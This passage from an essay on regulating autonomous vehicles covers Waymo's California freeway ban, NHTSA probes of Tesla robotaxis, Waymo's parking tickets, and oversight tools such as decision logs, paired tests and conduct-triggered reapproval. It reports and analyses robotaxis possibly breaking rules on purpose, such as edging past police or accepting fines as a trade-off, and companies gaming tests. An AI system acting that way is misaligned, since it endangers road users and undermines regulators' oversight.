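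Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on 5 November. The next day, on Interstate 280, highway patrol cars were holding back traffic so that a crew could clear debris. A Waymo edged towards a gap beside the patrol cars, and an officer swerved to block it. The Waymo then rejoined the stopped traffic. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* adds that the highway patrol had no contact with Waymo before or after the incident.

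The DMV's order took effect on 11 November and became public on the 17th. It applies to Waymo's permits for commercial service and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The department found that driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering construction zones where people were working. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026), Groveman said this happened despite restrictions and corrections after similar incidents on 18 May.

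Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt on Highway 101 and that no car had hit anything. It said it was working with the state to resume the service, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Although the order covered only California, Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets. The pause affected the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Trips on ordinary streets continued, as did freeway tests with a trained specialist in the car.

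The restriction on Waymo's cars on California freeways will last until the company shows that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Potter reported on 18 November that the DMV had given no timeline (*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and has often pointed to its safety record, which by its own figures shows 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers have. Both points have some merit, but a crash rate provides little evidence about a hazard that has not yet killed anyone, and the three cars in one closure seem to have made the same mistake. The order was proportionate in that it did not affect the much larger street service.

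The cars' aims are less clear. The one on Interstate 280 may have failed to recognise the patrol cars as police. Or it may have recognised them and still treated the gap as a chance to make progress, which would be more worrying after Waymo's move to more assertive driving. The video fits both explanations, but Waymo's logs might settle the question if they show how the software classified the patrol cars just before the car moved.

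The evidence also reached the public by chance, through a video of the traffic break that drew more than 3.3 million views. The notice procedure had been in force for four months, but there was no report that an officer had issued a citation. The incident might never have contributed to the order if nobody in the front row had been filming.

### Federal investigations

NHTSA can demand a company's data and press for a recall anywhere in the country. In October 2025 it opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, after reports that cars had run red lights or driven against traffic. Because a human supervises those cars, the agency has to separate what the software did from what the driver did or failed to prevent.

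In a newer case, NHTSA received a petition on 23 September 2026 alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis exceed the posted speed limit in active school zones. On 9 October it opened a file to decide whether to grant the petition. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) estimates that the petition concerns 1,000 vehicles. The file lists four reports, three of them from social media, and no crashes or injuries.

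Three video clips cannot show how often a fleet speeds, but Tesla's logs could, and they might also help explain why. If the cars pass through at the street's ordinary limit, they have probably missed the flashing sign or have an outdated map. If they slow down but settle a few kilometres per hour above the school limit, they more likely have a speed tolerance that somebody programmed or the network learned from human drivers. A company would correct the first fault with better perception or maps, but for the second it would have to decide what the car should value.

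Waymo's school-bus recall shows how useful independent records can be. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, and in December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles because they might drive past one. Austin's school district has cameras on its buses that film vehicles passing illegally, and it reported that Waymos were still doing so after the company had changed the software. Without those cameras, the district would have had little basis for disputing that the problem was fixed.

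After the construction-zone recall, too, the cars repeated the conduct it was meant to correct. A software recall can reach every car quickly, but only later driving shows whether it worked. Federal law also covers only unreasonable risks to safety, so NHTSA will rarely consider a car that holds up a bus or makes cyclists nervous.

### What 8,309 parking tickets reveal

San Francisco has a much longer record of tickets for parking than for driving. Between January 2025 and mid-July 2026 it gave Waymo 8,309 parking tickets, with fines totaling $957,008, according to city data that Gazetteer SF published in *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). The city issued 4,178 of these in 2025 and 4,131 in the first six and a half months of 2026, compared with only 589 in all of 2024.

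A larger fleet explains only part of the increase in Waymo's parking tickets, which Electrek's *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines* (2026) attributes to the company's growth. In 2024 Waymo had about 300 cars in the city, and each got a ticket roughly every six months on average. It now has more than 1,200 across the Bay Area, and in 2026 each has averaged a ticket about every two months. The rate per car has roughly tripled, perhaps because each car carries more riders than before or because wardens have become stricter.

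Waymo may be choosing to pay tickets for illegal stops so that it can serve riders at the kerb. Electrek quotes the safety researcher Phil Koopman: "the amount of money for a ticket is nothing to Waymo." The average fine was $115. If a warden catches one illegal stop in 200, the expected fine is 58 cents per stop, which is not much for sparing a rider a walk. Waymo was making more than a million trips a month in California by September 2025. Even if only a quarter of those were in San Francisco, the fines would come to about 20 cents a trip.

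The pattern of stops fits this explanation fairly well. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a robotaxi will typically stop in a restricted zone if the only alternatives are a busy road or a spot far from the rider's destination. Three places account for 15% of the tickets: 577 at 85 North Point Street near Fisherman's Wharf, 369 at nearby 150 Beach Street, and 288 on Drumm Street in the Financial District. The most common offence, with 2,038 tickets, was stopping in a stand reserved for buses or other particular vehicles.

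Other tickets do not fit that explanation. Carscoops reports that 138 of the 589 tickets in 2024 were for ignoring street-cleaning hours, and Gizmodo reports that Waymo has said some cars briefly park illegally while they wait for their next customer. In those cases there is no rider at the kerb to serve, so a cleaning schedule missing from the map seems a more likely cause than a calculated trade-off. The Next Web blames repeated tickets in Austin's tow-away zones on software that misidentifies where the car may stop.

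Herger (2026), in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*, argues that San Francisco has so few legal stopping places that a taxi can hardly avoid breaking the rules without leaving people far from their destinations. Human taxi drivers face the same shortage. But a robotaxi double-parked in a bike lane still forces cyclists into traffic, and the rider would usually lose only a minute or two by walking from the next corner.

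Waymo says that it pays its tickets "like any other driver" and is working with the city to reduce them. The tickets do not prove that its planner multiplies a fine by the odds of being caught. But a company with 577 tickets from one address knows that its cars are ticketed there, regardless of what information each car has. If Waymo could have moved the pick-up point and did not, it has in effect accepted the fines.

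The city's transport agency, SFMTA, publishes its citations with their locations in *Parking Citations & Fines*, so an outsider could test this. If the tickets at North Point Street stopped after a few months, Waymo probably learned of the problem and corrected it. If they continued at a steady rate, it was probably tolerating them. A large increase in the fine for repeat offences at one address would be a further test. It should reduce the number of tickets if Waymo was choosing to pay them, but not if the cause was a faulty map, at least until somebody at the company had a reason to correct it.

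### Logs of how the car weighed its options

Tickets and recalls come after the event, and a car that keeps learning may have changed again by then. One remedy is for the car to keep a record whenever the demands on it conflict, for instance when the fastest path crosses a solid line. The record would include the options the software considered, the predicted risk and delay of each, the rule or weight that decided between them, the passenger's current settings and the software version.

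Storing the records would be cheap. If each of 3,000 cars meets 50 such conflicts an hour for 12 hours a day, the fleet would produce 1.8 million records a day, which at 5 kilobytes each comes to 9 gigabytes. Reviewing them would cost more. Checking one in 10,000, at ten minutes each, would take 30 hours a day, or about four full-time reviewers. A large operator could afford that, but it could be a burden for a small one. The records would also reduce passengers' privacy, since they would show where people went and perhaps that they were late, ill or frightened.

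A good log could distinguish between the possible explanations of the Interstate 280 incident and show whether a car's software had identified a stop in a bus stand as illegal. It would work best for a modular planner or a rulebook. A model like Alpamayo normally has no scored alternatives to record, and its written explanation is a poor substitute. The log also contains only what the software detected. If the software missed the cyclist, the log will show no conflict, so auditors would have to compare some logs with the raw video.

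### The same scenes before and after an update

Paired tests compare the old and new versions of a vehicle without requiring an explanation of their behavior. The tester runs both versions through identical scenes and looks at where they differ. Suppose the old version crosses a solid line in 40 of 10,000 scenes and the new one in 55. If the testers had used two separate sets of scenes, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in eight. Using the same scenes gives them more information, because they can also see in which scenes only one version crossed the line.

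| | New version crosses | New version stays behind |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version crosses** | 38 | 2 |
| **Old version stays behind** | 17 | 9,943 |

The versions disagree in 19 scenes, and the new version crosses in 17 of them. If the update had made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand tries. Engineers can watch the 17 scenes to see what they have in common.

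The tester can also keep the software the same and change one feature of the scene, as Language2Drive did when it changed only the passenger's instruction. Adding "I'm late" should not reduce the gap the car leaves for a cyclist. Lengthening the delay in small steps would distinguish the two cars that looked identical at three minutes, since one starts to squeeze past at about 3.1 minutes and the other at 4. This is probably as close as tests of conduct can get to measuring a learned objective, but it measures only the trade-offs the tester thought to vary.

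Computing time is a minor expense. At 30 seconds a scene, both versions together need about 167 hours of simulated driving, which many machines can share. Building good scenes costs more. An independent body would have to keep some of them secret, so that companies could not train their models to pass them, and replace those that leaked or went out of date. With personalisation, covering 50 typical passenger histories takes 50 times as many runs, and a real passenger may still be unlike all of them. Simulation also provides no reports from cyclists about whether a car frightened them.

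### Approval that lapses when conduct changes

A regulator could use such tests to require renewed approval whenever the cars' conduct changes by more than a set amount. The trigger should be conduct rather than the amount of code changed, because a one-line change in a reward formula can make a car take many more risks, while thousands of new lines of code for the cabin screen may not affect driving. The regulator should measure the change from the last approved version, so that a company cannot make a large change in small steps without renewed approval.

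California already requires a form of renewed approval after something goes wrong. A company must submit data showing that it has dealt with the fault before the DMV lifts a restriction. The proposal would require that check before new software is used on public roads.

Delay is the main drawback. If a review takes six weeks and the update corrects a fault that sends cars into roadworks, road workers face six more weeks of danger. A regulator could let a company release an urgent correction at once and review it afterwards, if the correction only adds restrictions on what the car can do. The regulator would need to be careful even with this exception, because a car that stops more readily may block more ambulances. Companies might also put off worthwhile improvements to avoid the paperwork, particularly if the threshold for review is low.

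A high threshold lets a company make significant changes without new approval. If approval lapses only when the average passing gap shrinks by 20 centimetres, the company can pass every cyclist 19 centimetres closer. The average can also stay the same while the car leaves more room on wide roads and less on narrow ones, so the regulator would need separate limits for the places where people are most exposed.

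The regulator also renews approval only when there is an update, but a car's behavior can change without one. A car that adapts to its passenger changes between releases, and one with fixed software may behave differently when a city repaints its junctions or when human drivers learn to exploit its caution. The regulator would have to approve the range within which the car may adapt, then sample cars in service to check that they stay within it. For the passenger who likes to speed, the regulator would check both the car's actual speed and its stored estimate of the passenger's preference.
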